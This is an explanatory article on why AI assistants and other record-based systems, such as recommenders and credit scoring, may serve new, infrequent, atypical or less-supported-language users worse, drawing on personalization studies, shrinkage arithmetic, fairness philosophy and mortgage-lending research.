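# Unequal alignment quality for users with sparse or atypical interaction histories

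## How assistants adapt to a user, and what counts as being served worse

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Early versions did not use anything from a user's previous conversations. The large assistants now keep records of what users tell them and use those records in later answers, which is called history-based personalization. Some users leave no useful record because they are new, rarely use the assistant, have turned record-keeping off, or want things that few other users want. The assistant may serve these people worse than other users. Older systems that judge people by their records have the same difficulty. A streaming service has little information about a new subscriber's taste, and a lender struggles to price a loan for someone with hardly any credit history.

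Suppose a physical therapist and a patient with no medical background both ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and evidence-based treatment protocols, while the patient wants a few plain steps. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the best answer for one user hinders the other, and that neither is likely to volunteer the background that would determine which answer fits.

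Alignment quality is how well a system's answers fit what a given user wants and needs, including honesty and safety for that user. It depends on both the answer and the user, so the clinical answer above can score high for the therapist and low for the patient. For the same reason, an answer built for the average user poorly serves users who are far from average. Alignment quality also varies by task, since the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology.

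What a user wants can differ from what they need. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), personal preference shapes an answer only within the limits set by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In one of the survey's examples, a Christian user asks what happens after death and prefers an answer from scripture. Reporting what scripture teaches is honest, but asserting it as established fact would not be, even though it might please the user just as much.

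Even what users want is hard to measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and made the same choice in 51 of 75 cases. Because judgments are this inconsistent, establishing a gap of a few points between two groups of users takes many of them.

### From a record to an answer

The simplest way for an assistant to adapt to a user is to keep notes on them, which software adds to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic while the user chats, including their role, current projects and preferred working style. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that the system keeps updating, along with separate memories that a user can ask it to save. *Mitigating Over-Personalization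 in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that deployed assistants often put all this into the prompt as one flat list. The model may therefore read a note about someone's diet when answering a question about tax.

Notes of this kind change an assistant's answers. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania et al., 2025) used one language model to play 50 users with detailed profiles and a second to grade how well an assistant tailored its replies, on a scale from 1 to 4. Summaries of past interactions raised the grade on single-domain tasks from 2.13 to 2.59, while demographic facts such as age and gender raised it only to 2.16. The assistant was Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The test favored the summaries, because a language model had written them from the same preferences that the simulated user then acted on.

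A second route is retrieval, in which the system stores past chats, searches them when a new question arrives, and adds only the passages that seem relevant to the prompt. Claude does this through a search that the user can see in the conversation. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for past context only when it is likely to improve the response. Retrieval keeps the prompt short, but a long history helps only if the search finds the right passage.

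The model can also receive a user's record as numbers. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), an encoder reads a few of a user's interactions and turns them into a vector called a user embedding, which adjusts a small set of add-on weights that all users share. A new user needs no training run of their own, but the vector can steer the model only along directions learned from earlier users.

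Other methods do train for each person. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the model's original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that an input $x$ produces $W_0x + BAx$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the nearly 17 million in the original. Developers fit a separate $A$ and $B$ to each user's past behaviour. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) objects that training separately for each user scales badly and cannot keep up in real time. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) makes clear that, unlike retrieval, this approach uses the same fitted weights for all of a user's questions, whatever the topic.

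The last route runs through a reward model, a model that scores answers after training on human choices. An assistant can write several candidate answers and return the one with the highest score, or developers can use the scores to train the assistant itself. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ is

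$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b))}}$$

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference in their scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.2 points gives the higher-scoring option a 77% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

A personalized reward model makes the score depend on the user. In the design that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on, all users share a set of scoring directions, and each user has their own weights for how much each direction matters to them. In the back-pain example again, suppose the two directions are clinical detail and plainness. The technical answer scores 3 on detail and 1 on plainness, and the simple answer scores 1 and 3. The therapist's weights are 0.8 for detail and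 0.2 for plainness, which gives the technical answer 2.6 points and the simple one 1.4. The difference is the lead of 1.2, so the model predicts a 77% chance that the therapist will choose the technical answer. The patient's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the model predicts a 77% chance that the patient will choose the simple answer.

If we replace both users with a single average whose weights are 0.5 and 0.5, both answers score 2, and the model has no basis for choosing between them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same problem for one user who wants formal answers and another who wants casual ones. The shared reward averages their preferences and satisfies neither user.

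A newcomer is in roughly the same position as that average user. The system has no notes to paste, no chats to search and no choices from which to fit weights, so it falls back on its population prior, the assumptions it has learned from other users and uses until it has evidence about the new one.

### Four groups of users

That fallback serves some users worse than others. Newcomers have a short history only because they have just arrived, and it grows as they keep using the system. Infrequent users may never build up a long history, and what little the system has on them may also be out of date. Atypical users may have years of history, but their preferences or behaviour are rare in the data the system learned from. Some users speak less-supported languages, which have little training data or poor tooling compared with English. These users face a weakness in the underlying model that a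 full memory of their past interactions does not fix.

It is easy to treat "sparse" and "atypical" as one condition, since a system can be wrong about a person in either case. They are independent:

| | Common preferences | Rare preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse history** | The population prior is a good guess, and early answers are often fine | The prior is a bad guess, and the system has no evidence to correct it |
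| **Long history** | The record refines a guess that was already close | The record holds the evidence, but the system may lack the means to use it well |

More data is the obvious remedy in the upper right cell, but it may do nothing in the lower right cell, where the problem is what a personalized model has learned to represent. Language matters in every cell of the table, and one person can belong to several groups.

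Sparseness also depends on the task. Bose and colleagues observe that cold start, the problem of serving a user with no relevant history, recurs for people with long histories whenever a new task depends on preferences their earlier chats didn't cover. For example, someone who has discussed software with an assistant for two years is close to a new user when they first ask about a bereavement.

### The gap and the gain

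Two comparisons can show that a user is worse served, and they often disagree. The quality gap is the difference in alignment quality between two groups of users of the same system. The personalization gain is the difference between a user's quality with personalization and the same user's quality without it. With invented scores out of 100:

| User | With personalization | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
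| Regular user | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| Newcomer | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Atypical user with a long history | 60 | 65 | −5 |

The regular user scores 10 points higher than the newcomer, but neither has lost anything, because the newcomer gets the same answers they would get without personalization. The atypical user is harmed in the ordinary sense, because they would be better off without it. They trail the regular user by 30 points, of which 15 existed before personalization, 10 come from the regular user's gain, and 5 come from the atypical user's own loss. A study that reports only the 30-point gap does not separate these parts. The average across the three users doesn't show the loss either, since it rises from 75 to 76.7.

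Something similar happens in real prediction models. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a screening model for sleep apnea with and without patients' age and sex. Adding age and sex lowered overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Those groups had only 123 and 49 members, so the increases amount to about three more misclassified women and one more misclassified man, though Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the effects also appear on test data.

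Their constructed example shows this more clearly. In it, young men and old women all have a condition, while young women and old men do not. The model can account for being young and for being female separately, but it cannot represent the combination. The best personalized model then cuts total errors from 50 to 24, and all 24 fall on the young women, every one of whom the generic model had classified correctly. Personalization by age group is cruder than personalization by chat history, but in both cases a method that minimizes total error will make results worse for a few users if that produces a larger gain for others.

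One can test whether memory improves an assistant's answers by answering the same question with and without the user's memory and asking that user which answer they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with 87 people, using their own ChatGPT queries and memories. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%, and rated the rest about even. The results varied by model. Participants preferred answers with memory more often for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the answer with memory in only 30.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 59.5%.

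The team selected question pairs in which memory had substantially changed the answer, so these figures do not represent everyday use. They also pool the participants, so they do not show whether the same few people were repeatedly served worse. Automatic graders in the study chose the answer with memory far more often than the users did, which is a reason to discount the PersonaLens grades above. Those grades also came from an automatic grader, and they measured how tailored a reply was, not whether anyone wanted it tailored.

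A user with a negative gain can complain without comparing themselves to anyone else, because the company delivered a worse answer than the one it could have given without personalization. The user can also object on grounds of consent. People hand over personal information expecting better service, and Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that using it to give them worse predictions is coercive, since they would withhold it if they could.

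The gap also matters because it measures a disadvantage that the gain does not measure. A speaker of a less-supported language might score 60 both with and without memory. Personalization has not harmed this person, but they are still 30 points behind the regular user. If the two compete for the same job and both use the assistant to prepare, the person with the lower score is at a disadvantage.

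### Closing a gap by making answers worse

The company could close the 10-point gap between the regular user and the newcomer by switching off the assistant's memory of the regular user. This would lower the regular user's score from 90 to 80 without improving the newcomer's answers.

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) named this the Levelling Down Objection. It is aimed at the view that inequality is bad in itself, which implies that removing inequality is in one way a change for the better, even if this is done by blinding the sighted without helping the blind. Parfit notes that most egalitarians care about welfare as well as equality, so they can agree that the company should leave the memory on. To refute them, a critic must hold that turning it off would be in no way good. Parfit also describes an egalitarian view that escapes the objection, on which people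 who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own have a claim to be made better off, but not to have others made worse off.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common fairness methods in machine learning measure only the difference between groups, and so often reduce it by making results worse for the group that does better. They propose minimum standards that every group must reach. In the example above, a minimum of 75 would flag only the atypical user, at 60. Someone has to choose that number, though, and a minimum of 55 would flag no one.

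Mittelstadt and colleagues count a loss to the better served as levelling down only if it does nothing for the worse off. If a company moves engineers from memory features to first-day answers, the regular user may lose a little and the newcomer gain, and people can debate that trade on its merits. Switching personalization off for everyone would also be a trade, since the regular user would lose ten points and the atypical user would gain five. Switching it off only for the atypical user is better, because that user still rises to 65 and the regular user loses nothing.

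### Users who chose to leave no history

Parfit's phrase "through no fault or choice of theirs" matters here because an assistant's memory can be equally empty for a newcomer and for a long-time user who values privacy, but only the long-time user chose this. Claude's users can pause memory, erase it, or open an incognito chat that leaves no trace in it, and ChatGPT has temporary chats that neither create nor update memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* discusses the distinction between option luck, which results from such deliberate choices, and brute luck, which befalls people regardless of their choices. Brouwer and Kloeg's *Luck egalitarianism* (2024) states the school's central claim in terms similar to Parfit's, saying that a person suffers an injustice if they are worse off and neither chose that position nor are to blame for it. On the luck-egalitarian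 view, the newcomer has a claim to better service and the long-time user has a weaker one or none.

Worse answers may still be unfair to a user who chose to turn memory off, for at least two reasons. First, the company sets the terms of the choice. Someone who turns memory off because they fear a leak wants privacy, and accepts worse answers only because the product ties the two together. Second, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from relational egalitarians, who think that justice concerns how people relate to one another as equals, and that sorting their misfortunes into chosen and unchosen misses this. They might well ask whether anyone should have to give up privacy to be served as an equal.

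What an assistant remembers also depends on defaults that few users deliberately choose. Memory features vary by plan, region and employer. Anthropic also does not store health, religion, politics or similar subjects in Claude's memory unless the user opts in. This rule protects people, but it also means that someone with a chronic illness can have a long history that leaves out the illness, and with it the needs that make them unusual. A researcher who sorts users only by length of history will count that person as well served.

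## How quality depends on the length of a user's history

Most studies still group users by length of history because it is easy to count. A simple calculation shows how much a short history reduces alignment quality for different users.

### Mixing a user's record with the population average

Suppose an assistant must guess how much detail a user wants, on a scale where the average user is at 0. This user's true preference is a distance $d$ from that average. Each past interaction gives a noisy reading of this preference, because people choose inconsistently and some questions call for more detail than others. Let $n$ be the number of interactions, $S$ the variance of the noise in a single interaction, and $T$ the variance of true preferences between users.

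The assistant could go by the user's own average over the $n$ interactions. That average is right in the long run, but its expected squared error is $S/n$, which is large when $n$ is small. The population average contains no such noise, but it misses this user by $d$ every time. Shrinkage mixes the two, with weight $w$ on the user's own record:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{user's own average} + (1-w) \times \text{population average}$$

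Because the noise averages out to zero, the two kinds of error simply add up, and the expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 d^2 + w^2\,\frac{S}{n}$$

The term with $d^2$ is the cost of treating the user as average. The term with $S/n$ is the cost of trusting a few noisy readings. The ideal weight for this user depends on $d$, which the assistant does not know, but $d^2$ averages $T$ across all users. Putting $T$ in place of $d^2$ and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $(1-w)T = wS/n$, and so

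$$w = \frac{nT}{nT+S}$$

A user with no history gets a weight of 0, so the estimate is just the population average. The weight reaches one half when $n = S/T$ and approaches 1 as the history grows.

Now let $T = 1$ and $S = 4$, and compare a typical user at $d = 0$ with an atypical one at $d = 2$, two standard deviations from the average. Their expected squared errors are:

| Interactions | Weight on own record | Typical user | Atypical user | Average over all users |
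|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 2.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The typical user has an error of 0.16 after one interaction and 0.14 after twenty, so a short history barely increases this person's error. The atypical user's error is 2.72 after one interaction, seventeen times as large, and falls to 0.25 only after a long history.

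Yet the atypical user also gains the most from personalization. Without it, their error would be 4. One interaction reduces it by 1.28, and twenty reduce it by 3.75. The same user would therefore appear as the worst served in a study of the quality gap and as the main beneficiary in a study of the gain from personalization.

The typical user gains nothing, because the population average was already right for them and their own noisy record can only pull the estimate away from it. More generally, personalization lowers a user's expected error only if

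$$d^2 > \frac{TS}{nT+2S}$$

After one interaction, only users more than 0.67 from the average benefit. If preferences follow a bell curve, about half of all users are closer than this and end up slightly worse off. After twenty interactions, about 29% are still worse off. These losses are small, at most 0.16 after one interaction, and average quality across all users improves throughout.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* derives a similar condition for its language-model method, LINEUP. Fitting the model to a user helps only if the correction the user needs is large enough compared with the noise divided by the number of records. With a single preference and the weight chosen above, the paper's condition reduces to the inequality here, except that it averages $d^2$ over users.

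The paper also gives a rough idea of how noisy real records are. The team measured how much each of eight adjustments to the model helped on each question. Differences between questions from the same user accounted for 83% of the variation in this benefit for movie tagging and 61% for news categorization. In the example above, noise makes up 80% of the variation in a single interaction, which is plausible given these figures.

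The calculation probably overstates how well personalization works in practice. It assumes that the system knows $T$ and $S$, that every past interaction is equally relevant to the current question, and that the user's preferences don't change. Under those assumptions, a longer record can only help on average. Real assistants do not compute $w$, and some rely on a short record far more than they should.

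### The same users with more history

The cleanest way to measure the effect of history length is to keep the users and questions fixed and change only how much of each user's history the system receives. The LINEUP team did this on a news task from LaMP, a widely used set of personalization tests. The model assigned articles to one of 15 categories, using past examples from the same user. The test covered 6,033 articles and 49 users, who averaged about 220 records each. The team cut each history to its earliest 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 records and repeated the test at each length.

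LINEUP relies heavily on other people. It learns 32 small sets of add-on weights from a separate group of users, picks a few of them according to the new user's history, and adjusts the mix to the question. Only eight numbers are then fitted to the individual. The rival methods were retrieval of past records, a separate LoRA adapter for each user (a method called OPPU), and PerFit, which shifts the model's internal representations partly for everyone and partly for the individual. The percentages of articles that each method categorized correctly were:

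| Method | 1 record | 8 records | 32 records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Retrieval | 75.0 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| PerFit | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| OPPU | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| LINEUP | 80.6 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 82.2 |

With one record, retrieval and PerFit did worse than no personalization. Retrieval needed between 16 and 32 records to match the unpersonalized baseline, and PerFit was still almost six points below it at 32. With full histories, however, PerFit ranked second. A company that compared methods only on users with long histories could therefore choose one that lowers scores for new users by ten points.

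LINEUP was already ahead with one record and gained only 1.6 points from the rest of the history. A long history mattered more on macro-F1, which counts all 15 categories equally, however rare. LINEUP's macro-F1 rose from 0.560 with one record to 0.621 with the full history, while OPPU's rose from 0.536 to 0.556. This suggests that one record is enough for the common categories but that the rare ones need more.

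The single record's contribution is harder to determine. The comparison has no version of LINEUP with an empty history, so some of its early lead may come from the extra weights learned from other users. The team also simulated the 49 newcomers by shortening the histories of users with long records, and people who leave after one visit may differ from such users. The underlying model, Llama 2 7B, dates from 2023.

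On another LaMP task, writing news headlines, a longer history barely helped. LINEUP's word overlap with the user's real headlines was 0.219 with one record and 0.222 with the full history, compared with 0.186 without personalization. OPPU's overlap rose from 0.215 with one record to 0.216 with the full history. One headline can hardly reveal a person's whole style, so part of LINEUP's gain from 0.186 to 0.219 may come from extra training on headlines rather than knowledge of the user.

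The rise in quality with more history is clearer for long answers to questions. *PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 general reasons why an answer might suit someone, such as matching what they already know or respecting their practical constraints. For each request, its system selects the relevant reasons and adds them to the prompt along with retrieved history. With two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, quality rose quickly over the first few history items and then leveled off, with slight dips at larger numbers. The system's advantage over plain retrieval was clearest when there was little history.

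The dips do not fit the shrinkage formula. Su and colleagues suggest that irrelevant or competing preferences from other situations dilute the useful ones. *MoF* (2026) found a similar pattern when its system summarized each user from their most recent interactions. Its predictions of product ratings were best with about 128 interactions, and adding more did not reliably help. Users in LINEUP's version of that task averaged 960 records, so the best length may be a small fraction of a heavy user's history.

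*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reports the opposite. On movie tagging and on writing titles for scholarly papers, its system did best with the user's entire history, and keeping only the 10, 20, 30 or 50 records that best matched the question made results worse. A difference in methods could explain this. *Beyond Retrieval* trains the system to give less weight to records that don't help, so it can keep them all, while a keyword search may discard useful ones. Whether a long history helps thus depends partly on how well the system can ignore the records that don't.

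In conversation, a user can also make up for a missing record by saying what they want. A record still helped in the simulated-user test by Zhao and colleagues. On single-domain tasks, summaries of past interactions added 0.46 points, more than the 0.39-point gap between the best and worst of the seven assistants when none had any history. On tasks that span several domains, such as booking a flight, hotel and car together, the summaries raised the personalization grade from 2.01 to 2.32 and the share of tasks completed from 77.5% to 81.3%. Adding demographic facts and details of the user's situation to the summaries did not raise the grade further.

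Zhao and colleagues also graded each turn of the conversations. Personalization started low in conversations about movies and improved over several turns, and it rose steadily in those about music. In messaging tasks it fell in later turns, possibly because the conversation had turned to sending the message. A new user can correct a first film suggestion but has fewer chances to show a preference when sending a message.

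### New, occasional and regular users compared

Other studies compare people who have short histories with people who have long ones. This is closer to what happens in a real service, but it mixes two effects. Infrequent users may get worse results because the system has little information about them, or because they are harder to predict.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, split users into a cold group with at most three past interactions and a warm group with more. Their system, LRPRec, uses a user's past choices to pick the next film, game or musical item from 20 candidates. It also turns those choices into a vector that adjusts its own instructions. Across all users, this vector raised the share of correct picks from 45.0% to 49.5% on the film data and by 3 to 4 percentage points on the other two datasets.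 It improved results for both groups, but more for the warm group.

Two details weaken that result. The chart compares both groups with the simpler version's average over all users, so a cold group that is harder to predict would seem to gain less even if the vector helped it just as much. The simpler version also has the user's past choices in its prompt, so the experiment measures the value of one extra way of using a history rather than the value of having one.

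Researchers have made such comparisons for longer in recommender systems, which suggest products, films or places. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) examined three datasets of Amazon customers. Both simple and deep-learning models gave significantly better recommendations to a small group of active users than to the inactive majority. Reordering the recommendation lists under a fairness constraint narrowed the gap and raised overall quality, because most users were in the group that improved.

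The survey *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) shows the same gap between the most active 5% of users and everyone else. *CPFair* (2022) reports that two recommendation models scored about 1.0 for active users and 0.6 for inactive ones. Because these scores are rescaled to make the best result in the comparison 1 and the worst 0, they do not mean that inactive users got recommendations 60% as good. *The Unfairness of Active Users and Popularity Bias in Point-of-Interest Recommendation* (2022) extended this kind of audit to apps that suggest places to visit, with users divided into four levels of activity. It also cites earlier work in which people with less mainstream tastes received poor recommendations in every case, a disadvantage that more activity may not remove.

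More recent systems built on language models still show a large gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need SFT?*, predicted which place a user of the check-in app Foursquare would visit next. They called the bottom 30% of users by number of recorded outings inactive and the top 30% very active. In New York, the inactive group averaged 1.9 outings and the very active group 26.5. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the system's first suggestion was correct for three of the methods they compared:

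| Method, New York | Inactive | Normal | Very active | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine-POI | 22.5 | 33.1 | 38.2 | 34.7 |
| GA-LLM | 19.8 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 39.2 |
| Prompt-as-Policy | 25.2 | 39.3 | 43.6 | 40.2 |

Even with the best method, Wang and colleagues' own Prompt-as-Policy, very active users got a correct first suggestion 1.7 times as often as inactive users. With GA-LLM, a model fine-tuned on users' past movements, they got one 2.2 times as often. The results for Tokyo were similar. The best method's first suggestion there was correct 21.9% of the time for inactive users and 39.0% of the time for very active users.

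A method can score higher on average and still be worse for newcomers. Of the two older methods, GA-LLM beats Refine-POI by 4.5 points over all users but is 2.7 points worse for inactive ones. Prompt-as-Policy improves on GA-LLM for both groups, by 5.3 points for inactive users and 0.3 for very active ones, which narrows the gap between them.

Many studies exclude the users with the least history before testing begins. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, used Amazon reviews to predict how many stars a person would give a product. Their main tests follow the common practice of keeping only people and products with at least five reviews. This leaves 1,429 of 338,967 users (about 0.4%) for musical instruments and 6% for films and television. Averages over the remaining users therefore describe people with unusually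 long records, and the difference in quality between shorter and longer histories within that group may understate the difference across all users.

### Whether broadly trained models have narrowed the gap

An older recommender learns almost everything from its own users' clicks and ratings. A language model is also trained on a great deal of text about films, products and people, which should give it a better population prior. A better prior helps newcomers, but it narrows the gap between them and regular users only if it helps newcomers more.

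Tan and colleagues grouped people by how many past interactions they had in the training data, from one to ten. Language models given only a prompt generally predicted ratings better than deep-learning recommenders for people with five or fewer interactions, and generally did worse for people with more. A small language model fine-tuned on the review data usually beat the recommenders at every level, by a wider margin for people with five or fewer interactions.

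But these comparisons use the average size of the error, which may make a model that predicts what most people would say look better than it is. Across all users in the musical-instruments data, a prompted Llama model with 3 billion parameters was off by 0.56 stars on average, against 0.63 for a recommender called DIRECT. Its squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was higher, at 1.09 against 0.73. A model that leans towards the most common rating would produce this pattern, with small errors for most people and large ones for those who disagree. Tan and colleagues did not report squared error by length of history, so the advantage for newcomers may not extend to those with rare tastes.

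In the Foursquare study, selecting better evidence for the prompt improved results for inactive users, and much of that evidence came from other people's visits. With a fixed prompt, GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, served inactive users in New York worse than the fine-tuned GA-LLM did. It overtook GA-LLM only when Wang and colleagues trained a separate program to choose which evidence to include, such as nearby places or the time of day when people visit them. The same program improved results with the older Llama 2 by about 21%.

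Better models can also make a history more valuable. Su and colleagues tested four language models on the same long-form questions, first with no user history and then with up to ten retrieved items. A language model graded the answers, with these results:

| Model | No history | With history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.492 | 0.650 | 0.159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.435 | 0.575 | 0.139 |
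| Qwen3-8B | 0.327 | 0.416 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.376 | 0.445 | 0.069 |

A newcomer using DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets better answers than a regular user of either small model. But a history also makes more than twice as much difference with DeepSeek as with Gemma. If everyone moved from Gemma to DeepSeek, newcomers would get better answers but fall further behind regular users. Automatic graders can overrate personalized answers, as the comparison with ChatGPT users' own judgments showed. But DeepSeek and Gemini also gained more from history than either small model did on two sets of writing tasks scored by overlap with what the user actually wrote. This pattern did not hold on a fourth test, in which Qwen gained more than Gemini.

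Replacing an older system can leave newcomers worse off. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) compared a language model with an existing system for recommending podcast episodes. The language model was 57% more likely to include the right episode in its top ten suggestions for listeners with a history, but 48% less likely for simulated new listeners. It therefore roughly tripled the ratio of the first group's success rate to the second's.

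The older system had features designed for listeners with no history, and the language model's general knowledge did not make up for losing them. These listeners accounted for only about 2% of the data, so a drop in quality for them would barely change the average over all users.

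## Thin credit files: what lenders' uncertainty costs borrowers

Misjudgments are easier to study in lending than in podcast recommendation, because credit records show who later kept up with their debts, while nobody records what a listener would have preferred. The stakes are also higher, since an applicant whom a lender misjudges may be unable to buy a house. Economists have used credit records to measure how imprecise lenders' information is for different borrowers, and to estimate how many loans those borrowers miss out on as a result.

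### From a credit file to a score

Three nationwide credit bureaus in the US keep files on how people handle debt. A file lists the age, balance and payment record of each of a person's loans and credit cards, and any unpaid bills that have gone to debt collectors. A formula turns the file into a credit score, which lenders use to decide whether to offer a loan and on what terms.

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca et al., 2026) describes one common formula, VantageScore 4.0. Its scores run from 300 to 850 and predict how likely someone is to fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. Lenders typically call scores of 600 or less subprime and scores above 660 prime. The formula may use only information in the credit file, so it cannot use race, income, address or age.

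By the industry's usual convention, a score is a straight-line function of the logarithm of the odds of default, meaning failure to pay on time. If $p$ is the predicted probability of default, then

$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $b$ is negative, so that safer borrowers score higher. Equal steps in the score multiply the odds by equal factors. If a drop of 50 points doubles the odds of default, a drop of 100 points quadruples them.

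A thin file, meaning one with few entries, makes this prediction imprecise. Someone who has held one credit card for two years and never missed a payment may be careful or may have been lucky. One missed payment is just as hard to interpret. Over many accounts and years, good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the effect among US mortgage applicants. Their main measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who will not default as safer than one who will. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, so the score ranked 28% of pairs in the wrong order when files were thin and 15% when they were thicker.

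### How a good borrower gets refused

Suppose a lender rates applicants' reliability on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and approves anyone it estimates at 62 or higher. Each entry in an applicant's file is a noisy measurement of their reliability, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 10. Because the two standard deviations are equal, the best estimate gives the average of 50 the same weight as one entry, which is the shrinkage described in the previous section.

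Suppose an applicant's true reliability is 70 and every entry in their file reads 70. With four entries, the lender's estimate is $(4 \times 70 + 50)/5 = 66$, and the applicant gets the loan. With one entry, the estimate is $(70 + 50)/2 = 60$, and the lender refuses solely because the file has fewer entries.

The same arithmetic helps bad risks. An applicant whose true reliability is 40 gets an estimate of 42 with four entries and 45 with one. Whether thin files reduce lending overall therefore depends on how selective the lender is:

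| | One entry | Four entries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for a good risk (true reliability 70) | 60 | 66 |
| Estimate for a bad risk (true reliability 40) | 45 | 42 |
| Share of applicants approved, cutoff at 62 | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Share of applicants approved, cutoff at 44 | 80% | 75% |

People with thin files are as reliable as people with thicker ones, but they get half as many loans when the cutoff is high. When the cutoff is low, they get slightly more loans than people with thicker files.

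Economists call this statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps, and later Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain, developed the theory in the 1970s to explain unequal treatment of workers. An employer who finds a hiring test less informative for one group will judge that group's members more by the group's average, which holds back its best candidates. This can happen even if the employer dislikes no one. The lender above does not need to know an applicant's group, because the number of entries in the file is enough to produce the difference.

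### How much noisier scores are for some borrowers

Blattner and Nelson studied this in the US mortgage market. They got anonymized credit records for 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, from the credit bureau TransUnion and linked them to property deeds, mortgage lenders and a marketing dataset. They used people's names and neighborhoods to infer whether they belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They took income estimates from TransUnion and counted the bottom quarter of the sample as low-income.

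Rejected applicants are the main obstacle to such a study, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid a mortgage they never received. Leaving them out would hide part of the problem, since the differences in precision tended to be smaller among approved applicants. Blattner and Nelson instead used applicants' other debts, counting someone as defaulting if, two years after the application, their record showed a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line at least 90 days overdue. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan or card. Among approved applicants, default on these debts was highly correlated with mortgage default, although people may keep paying a mortgage while they miss card payments.

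VantageScore 3.0, the score they studied, was less precise for both disadvantaged groups:

| Mortgage applicants | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 | 13.7% |
| Minority | 0.805 | 19.5% |
| Higher-income | 0.868 | 13.2% |
| Low-income | 0.787 | 21.3% |

The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for low-income ones. $R^2$, the share of variation in default risk that the score accounts for, was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income ones. Inferring race from names and neighborhoods produces errors, so Blattner and Nelson repeated the test on approved loans whose borrowers had stated their own race and income. The low-income gap was about the same and the minority gap was slightly smaller.

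### Bad formulas or missing information

A score could be imprecise for minority borrowers because the formula fits them badly. The formula is fitted mostly to data from majority borrowers, and US law forbids scoring companies to use race, so they cannot fit a separate formula to each racial group. Better modeling could fix this. But if minority borrowers' files contain less information, no formula can recover the missing information.

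To tell these explanations apart, Blattner and Nelson built their own scoring models from the records of 364,979 applicants. The machine-learning versions used 219 facts from each credit file and predicted default about as well as the commercial score. They then trained a separate model for each group, which scoring companies may not do by race, and in another test gave both groups equal weight in training. Neither change meaningfully narrowed the gap. The separate models used much the same facts in similar ways, which suggests that similar patterns predict default in every group.

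Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes the next default harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by length, mix of accounts and past defaults. Differences between groups in the share of each type explained 46% to 53% of the gaps in precision. Thin files alone must explain less, since the nine types also reflect past defaults.

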